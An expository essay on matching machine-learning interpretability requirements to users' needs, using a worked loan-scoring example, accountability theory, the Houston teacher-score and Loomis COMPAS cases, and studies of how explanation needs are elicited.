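# Matching interpretability requirements for machine-learning systems to what their users need to understand

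## What it means to interpret a model's result

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose numerical settings a computer has fitted to past examples. Lenders, employers, hospitals and welfare offices use such models to help make decisions about people, and both the staff who act on a result and the people it concerns often need to understand it. Interpretability is the degree to which a given person can understand how or why a model produces its results. An explanation is information given to someone to help them understand a model or one of its results. A bank can send an applicant a full and accurate explanation that doesn't improve her understanding. An organisation that wants people to understand its model therefore has to find out what each of them needs to know, write that down as a requirement, and check that its explanations meet it.

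### Inputs, score, threshold, decision

Consider a lender with a very small model. It has three inputs, the facts about an applicant that enter the calculation: yearly income in thousands of euros, debt ratio (debt repayments as a percentage of income) and years in the current job. The model weights them and adds them up to get a score,

z = 1 + 0.05 × income − 0.08 × debt ratio + 0.2 × years in job

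and converts the score into an estimated probability of repayment,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where e is the constant 2.718… The conversion squeezes any score into the range between 0 and 1, and a score of 0 lands exactly on 0.5. The lender approves the loan when p is 0.5 or more. That cut-off is the threshold.

An applicant with an income of 40, a debt ratio of 45 and 2 years in the job scores 1 + 2 − 3.6 + 0.4 = −0.2, which gives a probability of 0.45. This is below the lender's threshold, so the lender refuses her. With a threshold of 0.4, she would have got the loan. Someone who asks for "the reason" may well want to know both why the model gave her 0.45 and why the lender set its threshold higher than that.

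This model is invented, but its formula, logistic regression, is standard. In practice, a training procedure would adjust the weights until the probabilities fit the records of past borrowers as closely as possible. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, cites a 2011 company document to report that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models using logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason for choosing it.

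### Why nobody can simply read a large model

The loan model consists of four numbers and a threshold, and anyone who can do the sums can follow it. A neural network, the kind of model behind image recognition and chatbots, also computes weighted sums, but it does so in layers. Each layer's sums pass through a simple non-linear function and become the input to the next layer. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019), the resulting internal state can consist of millions of interdependent values.

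A network's weights are hard to interpret more because they depend on one another than because there are so many of them. In the loan model, the weight of −0.08 means that one more percentage point of debt ratio lowers any applicant's score by 0.08. A single weight deep inside a network has no such fixed meaning, because its effect on the output depends on the other weights and on the input. An engineer with full access can print every weight and trace every multiplication for one applicant, and still be unable to give that applicant a reason for the result.

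Publishing a model doesn't guarantee that people can understand it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) distinguishes black boxes that are too complicated for any human to comprehend from those that their owners keep secret. Her example of a secret one is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Experts designed it by hand, and its documentation suggests to her that people could understand it if the company published it. Publishing the weights of a large network would help much less. The International AI Safety Report 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly, describes the behaviour of general-purpose models as often hard to predict "even for developers".

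A model is not interpretable just because its type is simple, though. Lipton argues that no linear model, rule list or decision tree is interpretable by nature, since the loan formula with three thousand inputs might be harder to follow than a compact neural network. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Silva, Freitas and Handschuh, 2019) makes the same point about rule-based systems, which can grow too large for their users to follow.

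### Interpretable to whom, and for what

Later authors most readily quote the definition in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, where Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability "to explain or to ...". The definition doesn't specify which human, but they suggest that the need varies with the task, the time available and what the person already knows. For example, a clinician at a bedside has moments, while a scientist looking for patterns in a large data set may have days. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) accordingly ask who needs to understand a system, and sort the people around it by role to work out what each wants.

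Interpretability therefore depends on the model, the person and the task. A statistician can understand the loan formula at a glance, while an applicant who has never seen an exponential may get nothing from it. The statistician can compute any applicant's probability by hand, but to find out whether the model puts young people at a disadvantage, she also needs data on how closely years in the job tracks age among the people who apply.

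Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, turn this relation into a formal test. Let m be the model, h the user's own way of reasoning, and τ a translation from the model's terms into the user's. The model is interpretable to that user if, for every input x,

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

A person can get an answer in two ways. She can run the model and translate its output into terms she understands, or she can translate the inputs into those terms and work out the result herself. If both methods always give the same answer, she correctly understands what the model does. If they agree only for some inputs, her understanding is partial, so interpretability comes in degrees. Checking every combination of inputs is infeasible for a large model, since even a hundred yes-or-no inputs allow about 10^30 combinations.

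A user can also predict a model's outputs without understanding the model. A loan officer who has watched refusals for years may guess nearly every outcome and have no idea what drives it. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) call the ability to predict outputs essential but insufficient. They add, among other conditions, that the model must be of a kind the user can reason about. For example, someone who reasons only by adding up weights needs a model that works the same way.

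### Two words that authors use in different ways

Much of the literature prefers the word "explainability", sometimes as a synonym for interpretability and sometimes in contrast to it. Lipton complained in 2016 that interpretability had no agreed meaning. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still finds three rival positions: that interpretability makes explainability possible, that explainability makes interpretability possible, and that the words mean the same thing. Of the 15 people from industry and academia interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 treated the terms as interchangeable.

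Some fields draw their own distinction between interpretability and explainability. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) uses "interpretability" for a model's structure and "explainability" for its scientific content, meaning the link between what the model has learned and what the field already knows. In these terms, being able to read −0.08 off the loan formula is interpretability, and connecting that figure with what economists know about debt and default is explainability.

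This matters in practice because a contract that asks for an "explainable" system could mean any of these things. Lipton recommends fixing one definition before making any claim. Tomsett and colleagues and Mittelstadt and colleagues come close to a workable definition, in which an explanation is what someone provides and interpretability concerns how much the recipient understands. This definition is useful because it means a supplier can't make a model interpretable merely by attaching explanations to it.

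### Whole models and single results

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish global interpretability, knowing what patterns a model follows in general, from local interpretability, knowing the reasons for a specific decision, such as the rejection of a loan application. They expect global interpretability to matter for scientific understanding and detecting bias, and local interpretability to matter when someone needs a justification.

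An explanation can come from the model itself if the model is simple enough for a person to follow directly. Such a model is called inherently interpretable. Rudin compares COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, with a short list of if-then rules that an algorithm called CORELS produced from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On the Broward County data, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions. Rudin concludes that for data of this sort, with a modest number of meaningful inputs, a model that nobody can follow is often no more accurate than one that people can. She says interpretability is much harder to define for images.

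Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, list the usual reasons many teams still build complicated models: better performance on the data set in question, less manual preparation, and ready-made software. Those teams then need post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training. To describe a whole model, a developer can train a small decision tree to imitate its outputs. To explain one result, a well-known method called LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs. The weights indicate which inputs mattered near that case. Lipton points out that post-hoc explanations don't require giving up predictive performance. However, most such methods are approximate, so the simple description may differ from what the model computes.

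### Three explanations of one refusal

The loan model is small enough to explain exactly in several ways, so it shows how different correct explanations can be. The lender could give the refused applicant the formula and the threshold. These explain the whole model, and she can put in her own figures to explain her own result. But the weights describe associations in past data, which aren't necessarily causal. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk, vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the inputs also include signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity.

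Or the lender could give her a feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the result. The shares need a point of comparison. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 50, a debt ratio of 35 and 5 years in the job, and so a score of 1.7. The refused applicant's score of −0.2 is 1.9 lower, and multiplying each difference by its weight divides up that gap exactly. (Another comparison group would give other shares.)

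A counterfactual explanation states which change in the inputs would have changed the result. Rudin gives the example of a letter telling an applicant that she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. Here the applicant's score missed the threshold by 0.2, and any one of three changes would have been enough to reach it.

| Input | Applicant | Average applicant | Share of the gap in score | Value that would have sufficed |
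| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income (thousand euros) | 40 | 50 | 0.05 × (40 − 50) = −0.5 | 44 |
| Debt ratio (%) | 45 | 35 | −0.08 × (45 − 35) = −0.8 | 42.5 |
| Years in job | 2 | 5 | 0.2 × (2 − 5) = −0.6 | 3 |

All of these figures are true to the model, but they leave different impressions. From the attribution, she would conclude that debt was the main problem. But the attribution explains her distance of 1.9 from the average applicant, and she needed only 0.2 to be approved. Bringing any one of the three inputs to the average would have been more than enough, so no single input was *the* reason for the refusal. The counterfactuals are also incomplete, because they omit combinations of smaller changes that would have worked, such as an income of 42 with a debt ratio of 43.75.

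### Which one serves whom

Liao and Varshney match explanations to questions, with attributions answering "why this result?" and counterfactuals answering "how could I get a different one?" By that reckoning, the applicant wants the counterfactuals if she means to apply again. If she suspects that the lender has her debts wrong, she needs an explanation that shows the 45% it used, so that she can check it against her own records. The loan officer, who has many files to get through and a customer to answer, can probably do most with the attribution. An auditor looking for discrimination learns little from one refusal and will want the formula and the records of everyone the lender has scored. In *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from a University of York programme on the safety of autonomous systems, Ward similarly says that developers mostly need to understand the whole model, while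 end-users need to understand individual decisions.

These pairings are plausible guesses, and a lender should check them with the people concerned before building on them. An explanation requirement is a written statement of what a system must explain, to whom, when, in what form, and how someone will test it. Verification checks that the system meets its written requirements, and validation checks that those requirements meet the users' needs. Suppose the lender requires every refusal letter to give, for each input, the value that would have led to approval. A tester can verify the letter by putting 44, 42.5 and 3 into the formula one at a time and checking that the result is 0.5 each time. The requirement would still fail validation if most refused applicants wanted something else, such as a way to check that the lender had their income right.

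## Why those who decide with a model owe an explanation

A lender could refuse a loan without giving its reasons. Whether it owes the applicant an explanation depends on whether it is accountable for the refusal, and to whom.

### What it means to be accountable

The public-administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, an auditor, a professional body or a single person, such as a manager or a journalist. The consequences can be informal. Many ombudsmen, for example, can't punish anyone but can still secure redress. If no consequences are possible, Bovens thinks the actor is only providing information.

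The lender is accountable to the applicant if it has to consider her complaint and may have to reverse its refusal. If it can ignore her complaint, it may still be accountable to a regulator or a court that takes up her case.

Bovens regards transparency as necessary for accountability, because a forum needs information, but not as sufficient. If the lender put its formula on a website, it would be more transparent, but nobody in particular would have to examine the formula, and the lender wouldn't have to reply to anyone.

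Trust is different from accountability, since customers can trust a bank that is accountable to nobody. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* that explanations can even reduce trust, which is a good outcome if the bank's reasons were bad.

Legal liability, the duty to bear the legal consequences of a harm, can exist without any explanation. Under American product liability law, a manufacturer whose badly designed product injures someone has to pay, regardless of how it arrived at the design.

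The argument for explanations starts from the principle that people and organisations that make high-stakes decisions about others should have to answer for them. Answering for a decision means giving reasons, and those reasons are useful only if the person asking can assess them. How good an explanation has to be therefore depends on who is asking. Critics have objected to every step of this argument.

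### Which decisions call for an answer

Explanations take time that people could spend on other things. Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that newly qualified doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, but experienced doctors, who make fewer errors and whose time is worth more, do not. They think people expect an explanation when a decision affects someone other than the person who made it, someone could act on an error if it were discovered, and there is some reason to suspect one. Suspicion might arise because a lender never checked an applicant's credit report, or because two similar applicants got different results. All three conditions are matters of degree.

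A loan refusal affects someone else, and the lender could reverse it. The requirement that there be a reason to suspect an error is harder to meet, because an applicant who knows nothing about how the lender decided will seldom have one. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, describes the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every employer rejected him. He learned only from a friend that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most rejected applicants don't have a friend with inside knowledge or a lawyer in the family.

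Vredenburgh bases the duty to explain on informed self-advocacy, her term for people's abilities to have a say in an institution's rules, plan their lives to meet them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. People need these abilities most where others have authority over them and they can't realistically leave, as with a welfare office or, in many societies, the credit system. If they can't find out the rules, they can't follow them or show that someone has misapplied them.

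Karlan and Kugelberg's *No right to an explanation* (2025) rejects a general right to an explanation. According to a summary by MINT, a research group they are affiliated with, they consider such a right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. This is a good objection to requiring an explanation for every decision, but it has less force against Vredenburgh's version of the right, which exempts low-stakes decisions and requires more of institutions that impose harms or withhold entitlements than of those that hand out benefits.

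### Whether test results could replace reasons

Statistics about a model's performance can't establish whether a particular decision was wrong. A lender might still offer them in place of reasons, showing, for instance, that its model predicts repayment better than its staff did and treats men and women alike. Doshi-Velez and colleagues agree that such statistics can justify or discredit a system, and that some discrimination shows up only in aggregate.

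Suppose the refused applicant's debt ratio was 40, but a clerk typed 45. With the right figure, her score would have been 1 + 2 − 3.2 + 0.4 = 0.2, which gives a probability of 0.55, and the lender would have approved the loan. Auditors could check ten thousand loans and find the model excellent, and her refusal would still be a mistake. To discover the mistake, she needs to know that the lender used 45.

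Evidence about one's own case may not be enough either. Vredenburgh's example is a job applicant who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score. She may not know that the employer was using the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that credit scores are a doubtful sign of it. To object, she needs what Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation, which gives the rule the employer applied and the employer's reasons for thinking it appropriate. The deployer, the organisation that uses the model in its decisions, has to supply those reasons because no analysis of the model can.

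In some cases people need to know only the general rule. The Australian government looked for welfare overpayments with an algorithm that spread a claimant's income evenly over the year. Someone who earned 13,000 dollars in six months and nothing for the rest of the year would appear to have earned 500 dollars every fortnight, including the fortnights when she was out of work and entitled to benefits. According to Vredenburgh, once campaigners had publicised the method, people could show that their debt notices were wrong, even without a detailed explanation of their own case.

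### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors use some treatments without knowing why they work. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a paper sceptical that AI will make medicine more humane, quotes the cardiologist Eric Topol's example of electroconvulsive therapy, which is highly effective against severe depression although nobody knows how it works. The paper also reports the philosopher Alex John London's conclusion that accuracy should take priority over interpretability when the two conflict in medical AI. Members of the public seem to lean the same way. In a citizens' jury study, participants were less likely to put interpretability above accuracy in health care than in other settings.

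However, a psychiatrist who recommends electroconvulsive therapy can still give reasons. She can say that the patient has severe depression, that the treatment has worked for similar patients and that other treatments have failed, and the patient can question each reason. A doctor who relies on an opaque but well-tested model can give similar reasons. But the doctor can't say which facts about this patient produced the model's result, and so may not notice if it rests on a mislabelled scan.

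London's argument shows that a decision-maker can be accountable without knowing the mechanism. It is most convincing where good trials exist and the patient resembles the people in them. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the computer scientist Kyunghyun Cho, who considers interpretability useful but not always necessary, says that knowing how a drug works helps predict which other populations will benefit. The argument is also weaker for lending, because a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Accuracy and interpretability may also conflict less often than London assumes, if Rudin is right about simple models.

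### People are opaque too

A loan officer can't trace the signals in her own brain, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that people are notoriously inaccurate about why they decided something. American juries don't have to explain their conclusions. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) describe the resulting objection that demanding more of algorithms than of traditional decision-making sets a double standard, citing Zerilli and colleagues among others.

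Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, replies that those who say people can't explain their actions rarely act on that belief, since they still ask others for explanations. He admits that people lie and that their explanations are often incomplete. But people can describe how they expected their actions to turn out, which is part of what we want from an explanation.

That argument defends human explanations but doesn't say what to expect of a model. Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose that wherever the law would require a person to explain a decision, it should also require an explanation when a model is involved, so that nobody can use a model to avoid giving one. This standard calls for an account of how particular facts affected the outcome, not of a network's neurons or weights. Vredenburgh's right to explanation likewise covers both algorithms and opaque bureaucracies.

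In one respect, a model's decision is easier to explain than a person's, because a tester can run the model again with one input changed, which is impossible with a loan officer's judgement. There is also less reason to excuse a model from explanation. One justification for letting juries keep silent is that public scrutiny might push them towards popular but legally incorrect verdicts, and scrutiny doesn't sway a model's output in this way. However, a lender that has deleted the inputs can't reconstruct the model's result, whereas a loan officer who kept no notes may still remember why she refused someone. The lender therefore has to decide to keep the inputs before anyone complains.

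### Reasons that the questioner can assess

Different forums want different information and apply different criteria, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A court may want to know whether a loan refusal was lawful, while an auditor may check whether the lender followed its own procedures.

Many affected people may be unable to assess any adequate explanation. Huang and Grote cite the argument that interpreting explanations of algorithms takes statistical literacy and knowledge of the field, which laypeople often lack. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that simplifying is also risky, because a rough approximation of a model can help an expert who knows where the approximation fails but mislead someone who doesn't. Tailoring an explanation to each person could be very expensive.

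Vredenburgh answers that institutions should explain their rules in general terms and give people free access to experts who can help them use the explanation. Welfare caseworkers have long provided this kind of help. When Indiana automated its decisions about welfare eligibility, a state senator complained that people denied benefits for "failure to cooperate" no longer had anyone to ask which paper or signature was missing. An adviser can therefore assess the reasons on the affected person's behalf. This makes the duty to explain more realistic, but only if someone pays for the advisers.

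Lipton worries instead that the demand for interpretability is too vague for anyone to satisfy. Machine-learning researchers often say that doctors won't accept a diagnosis from a neural network without an explanation, but he says few have asked doctors what they want. Some demands are impossible to meet. If people want whoever decides on loans to understand what a loan is, no explanation of a model fitted to past loans will satisfy them. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, he adds that the economic role of an interpretability method is often "to placate a consumer".

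The remedy is to find out what the questioner wants to know. Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest that a useful explanation of a decision answers at least one of these questions:

- What were the main factors?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar cases get different decisions, or two different cases the same one?

A lender can answer all of these questions by varying the inputs and recording the results, without examining the model's internals or revealing trade secrets. However, it needs data on the characteristics in question. For example, it can't find out whether some inputs act as a stand-in for age unless someone has recorded people's ages.

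### Houston's secret teacher scores

From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district rated teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical model licensed from the software company SAS. The model compared the growth in the test scores of a teacher's students with the state average. The ratio of the result to its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, determined which of five ratings the teacher got. A ratio below −2 meant the lowest rating. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

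The teachers' union and nine teachers sued. They had received a general description of the method and a list of the students whose scores counted towards their own. They couldn't see the equations, the source code or the full test data. SAS withheld its code and algorithms even from the district, which never audited the scores. The district conceded that a teacher could not recompute her own score, and the teachers' expert tried and failed despite having far more access to the code. Because the model compared teachers with one another, a mistake in one score could also affect everyone else's. The district told teachers that it couldn't correct a single score without paying to run the whole analysis again.

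A public employer in Texas has to give a teacher the reason for her dismissal in enough detail for her to show any error. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their value-added scores were correct. It compared them to air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over a drug test and couldn't have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed. The court allowed the claim that teachers couldn't check their scores to proceed but rejected the others, including the claim that the scores were an irrational way to judge teaching. The two sides settled that October, as Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*. According to the AFT, a national teachers' union,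 the district agreed to restrict its use of such scores.

Many explanations of the model would not have helped these teachers much. A feature attribution might have told a teacher that her maths classes had pulled her score down. If a bug in the code or a mistake in another teacher's data had caused the low score, the attribution would have repeated the error. To check her score, she needed the equations and the data, or an independent expert who could use both to recompute it. The district objected that this would expose SAS's trade secrets. The court replied that the proper remedy was to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone.

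A plain statement of the rating rule could still have helped some of the teachers. Their expert testified that scores of −2.01 and −1.99 did not differ meaningfully, yet they led to different ratings. A teacher just below the cutoff could have used that argument without seeing any code.

### A risk score at sentencing

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report for the sentencing judge included his COMPAS scores, which put him at high risk of reoffending on all three of the tool's scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores. His sentences included six years of confinement in total.

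On appeal, Loomis's lawyer, Michael Rosenberg, argued in *Reply Brief of Defendant-Appellant* (2016) that a defendant could dispute the facts in an ordinary report but not the COMPAS scores, because he couldn't find out how his answers had led to them. The corrections officers who carried out the assessments had no training in how COMPAS weighted the questions. Loomis knew that COMPAS took gender into account, but not how. An expert witness testified that the judge couldn't know whether COMPAS was comparing Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California.

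The Wisconsin Supreme Court, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), upheld the sentence. It held that judges may consider COMPAS scores within certain limits, and that other, independent factors supported the decision in this case. The sentencing judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. The court also required that the scores come with warnings about the tool's limitations, as ProPublica reported in *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016).

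The Houston district, too, had argued that its scores were only one factor, but the Texas court could not believe this because the district had a target for removing low-scoring teachers. In both cases, the claim to an explanation was stronger the more the decision depended on the score.

If Loomis had known the weights, he could have checked whether a wrong answer had raised his score. He could also have argued that the judge was counting his criminal record twice, once on its own and once through COMPAS. He might not have needed the weights to learn how gender affected his score, since the company could have rescored his answers as a woman's and told him the difference. But the judge would have imposed the same sentence anyway, so none of this would necessarily have shortened it.

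An explanation of the score would not have resolved Loomis's other complaints. Rosenberg quoted the developers' guide, according to which COMPAS can identify groups of high-risk offenders but "not a particular high-risk individual", and argued that a sentence must be based on the individual. The report to the judge had warned against using the scores to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone, but the judge cited them anyway. In these complaints, Loomis was disputing whether courts should use such a score for sentencing at all. Huang and Grote separate justifying a model's use from challenging a single decision, and they hold that the model's developers and the authorities that use it must show that it is reliable.

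## Who needs to interpret a result, and how to find out what they need

The Houston teachers and the judge who sentenced Eric Loomis all had to interpret scores, but they needed to find out different things about them. A promise to make the scores understandable to "the user" would not have helped the teachers or the judge. Designers have to identify explanation needs, which are what a particular user must find out from a result to do a particular task.

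*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that helps doctors make decisions. Doctors have to reconcile its output with their own clinical judgement and justify their recommendations to patients. Patients may have to explain the decision to their families, and other staff need to know how it affects the treatment they give. A design document could call all of these people "end users", even though their needs differ.

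### Sorting people by role

Many researchers start with a list of roles. Ward's guidance from York mainly separates developers from end-users. Tomsett and colleagues list six roles: people who create the system, operate it, make decisions with it, are affected by those decisions, examine the system, or have their data used to train it. For the lender, the last group is past borrowers, whom a project team could easily forget. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies and identified three roles. Builders develop models, "breakers" such as domain experts and auditors look for faults in them, and consumers act on the results.

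One of those interviewees was a medical doctor who worked as a data scientist on models of patients' deterioration and death. Suppose a doctor like this also treats patients with the help of such a model. She is both a developer and an end-user, so by Ward's distinction she needs explanations of the whole model and of individual results, but it's unclear when she needs which. Hong and colleagues accept that one person can have several roles, but that doesn't settle the question either. Other researchers rank people on a scale from novice to expert, which helps even less here because her expertise stays the same while her needs change. In the office she may want to compare two versions of the model, and at the bedside she has a few minutes to decide whether to believe one alarm.

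Some people who need to interpret a result are hard to place in a list of roles. Suppose a refused loan applicant takes her letter to a debt adviser. The adviser didn't build the model, doesn't use it to make decisions and wasn't scored by it. The closest role is "examiner", but the adviser examines one applicant's case, not the whole system. A lender working from a list of roles might overlook advisers and leave the information they need out of its letters.

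### Sorting people by what they know and what they want to do

Suresh and colleagues describe what people know separately from what they need. Formal knowledge comes from long education, instrumental knowledge from practice with tools, and personal knowledge from someone's own life and culture. Each kind can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider surroundings, such as a history of discrimination in lending. For example, an applicant who was refused a loan knows her own debts better than anyone else, even if she knows no statistics.

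One framework divides users' needs into three levels. The top level contains long-term goals, such as understanding or trusting a model, which are too broad to design for directly. The middle level contains seven objectives, including improving a model, justifying an action to someone else and contesting a decision. The lowest level contains tasks that someone can do right away, such as judging whether one prediction is reliable. The same task can serve several objectives. For example, a loan officer may check a prediction's reliability before acting on it, and an applicant's lawyer may check it to contest the decision.

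This accounts for the doctor, whose needs change during the day although her knowledge doesn't. It also covers the adviser, since Suresh and colleagues expect lawyers, judges and activists to contest decisions about other people. But the scheme describes one person at a time, and here the adviser and the applicant share the work. The adviser can tell whether a debt ratio of 45% is too high for this lender, but only the applicant can tell whether the figure is correct. The lender also has to know whether it may discuss the applicant's finances with the adviser, which depends on the adviser's role.

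The scheme is also laborious, because three kinds of knowledge in three contexts, seven objectives and five tasks allow 315 combinations, and most people have more than one kind of knowledge. A lender could use roles to decide whom to interview, then note what each person is trying to do, what they already know and how much time they have. It should also note when they need the explanation. Liao and Varshney point out that a doctor may want an overview of a model when she starts using it and the reasons for one patient's result when she treats that patient.

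### Needs as questions

Most people can say what they want to know about an AI system, even if they can't say whether they need a feature attribution. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) therefore built a bank of questions that users ask about these systems. They started with questions that existing explanation methods could answer, wrote them on cards, and discussed them with 20 designers at IBM. They also asked the designers which questions users would ask, and collected 170. Of these, 124 fitted the categories on the cards, 22 were too specific to one product, and 24 led to additions such as how the system changes over time, what a term means, and what happened to other people who used the system.

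The bank has nine categories, and each has a counterpart for the loan model:

| User | Task | Question | Suitable explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New loan officer | Learn to use the result | What does 0.45 mean, and what should I do with it? | It is the estimated probability of repayment, and the lender refuses anyone below 0.5 |
| Loan officer | Discuss a refusal with the customer | Why this result? | Debt ratio accounts for 0.8 of the 1.9 points between her score and the average applicant's |
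| Loan officer | Answer a customer who expected a loan | Why not an approval? | A comparison with an approved applicant who differed only in having a debt ratio of 42% |
| Loan officer | Decide whether to ask a colleague to review the case | How reliable is the model? | The repayment rate of borrowers just above the threshold, with a warning that nobody knows how refused applicants would have done |
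| Refused applicant | Qualify next time | How could I get a different result? | With the other inputs unchanged, a debt ratio of 42.5% or an income of 44 would be enough |
| Adviser | Compare repayment plans | What if her debt ratio fell to 40%? | The probability would rise from 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Approved applicant with average figures | Decide whether to change jobs before borrowing | What can change without affecting the result? | Years in the job could drop to 0, because the score would still be 0.7 |
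| Auditor | Look for age discrimination | How does the model work in general? | The formula and threshold, along with the ages and results of everyone scored |
| Developer | Decide whether to use the model in another country | What data did it learn from? | The source, dates, size and gaps of the repayment records |

The applicant for whom a clerk typed 45 instead of 40 needs to ask which figures about her the lender used. None of the nine categories in the question bank quite covers this, because the one on data concerns the examples that trained the model. A lender that relied on the question bank alone could answer every question in it and still leave the clerk's error undiscovered.

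### What studies of users found

The IBM designers often ranked questions about why the system had produced a particular result at the top. They repeatedly ranked questions about the model's performance at the bottom, especially for users who knew little about AI, and they seldom prioritized what-if questions. But the designers were answering on behalf of their users, and Liao and colleagues admit that the results reflect only designers' views.

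Lay people chose different explanations for different purposes in *Invisible Users* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2023). The 32 participants, who had no technical background in AI, considered four situations: estimating a house price, checking their risk of diabetes, buying a self-driving car and studying birds for an exam. For each purpose, they chose from cards that showed different explanations. When deciding whether to trust the AI, they picked information about its performance in 20 of 38 cases, as often as any other card. They picked a counterfactual example in only 7 of those 38 cases, but in 18 of 22 when they wanted to improve their own predicted result.

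The designers may therefore have underrated two kinds of explanation that lay people want. But the designers were thinking of people using business software, many of them at work, while Jin's participants were imagining personal decisions. The counterfactual figures are more informative than any overall ranking because they show how much people's choice of explanation depends on their purpose, so a lender that asked people which explanation they liked best without giving a purpose would learn little.

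Practitioners have purposes that lay people don't share. Hong and colleagues' interviewees spent much of their time comparing models, including new versions with old ones, but had no established method for this. They also used explanations to win colleagues' trust. One looked past the top few inputs, which tended to be obvious, to the fifth or sixth, where he might find something new that the business could influence. Hong and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and those of their interviewees. Most interviewees built models, so what the study reports about doctors and bank staff is largely second-hand. For example, a data scientist in health care said that doctors wanted to know which aspects of a patient they could change.

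People whom a system might affect also ask why it exists. For *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people with little or no experience of AI. Twelve, mainly job-seekers and employment counsellors, asked about an algorithm the Austrian employment service had planned to use to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work. Like the loan model, it was a logistic regression. The other twelve, mostly retired people, asked about a wristband that detects falls and monitors older people's health. Everyone had to vote on whether to adopt the system they had asked about.

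Participants wanted to know what the deployer intended, who was responsible, what would happen to people afterwards and how someone could misuse the system. The IBM question bank contained none of these questions, but it did include most of their questions about data and technical workings. Participants who saw high risks asked about intentions, and those who saw low risks asked more about how the system operated. Five participants voted for the employment algorithm and six voted against it, while all but one accepted the wristband.

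The vote probably prompted some of these questions. Someone deciding whether a public service should adopt an algorithm has to ask what it is for, whereas a loan applicant the bank has just refused may care more about her own figures. Even so, the job-seekers' questions resemble Vredenburgh's demand for the reasons behind a rule.

Researchers have more recently studied how people reason before they see any explanation. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked ten people how they spot fake online reviews. The participants mentioned details of real experience, a coherent story, plausible emotions and the reviewer's motives. The researchers then had a language model write explanations in those terms, which 166 other people found more understandable, satisfying and persuasive than highlighted words. Fake reviews are low-stakes,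 but a lender could also ask applicants what they think makes someone creditworthy before it drafts any letters.

### Interviews, focus groups and surveys

Obaidi, Klünder and colleagues (2025), in *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?*, compared three ways of collecting explanation needs at a large German IT consultancy. The software in question was a personnel management system, not a machine-learning model, but the procedure would suit either. An interview that follows the version they recommend goes like this:

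1. Ask about the person's job and how long and how often they have used the system.
2. Let them use it for three minutes.
3. Say briefly what an explanation need is, and ask for theirs without suggesting any.
4. Ask follow-up questions.
5. Show a list of types of need, with examples, and ask what they would add.
6. Sort the needs by type, and ask whether anything is missing.

A focus group follows the same steps with several people and a moderator. The two groups in this study each had six members and lasted a little over 70 minutes. A survey covers the same steps in writing. Of the 895 people who started the survey, 277 finished it, and 188 gave usable answers.

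| Method | People | Distinct needs | Distinct needs per person | Distinct needs per hour of staff time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Focus group | 6 | 27 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Interviews | 9 | 133 | 14.8 | 11.5 |
| Survey | 188 | 364 | 1.9 | 9.3 |

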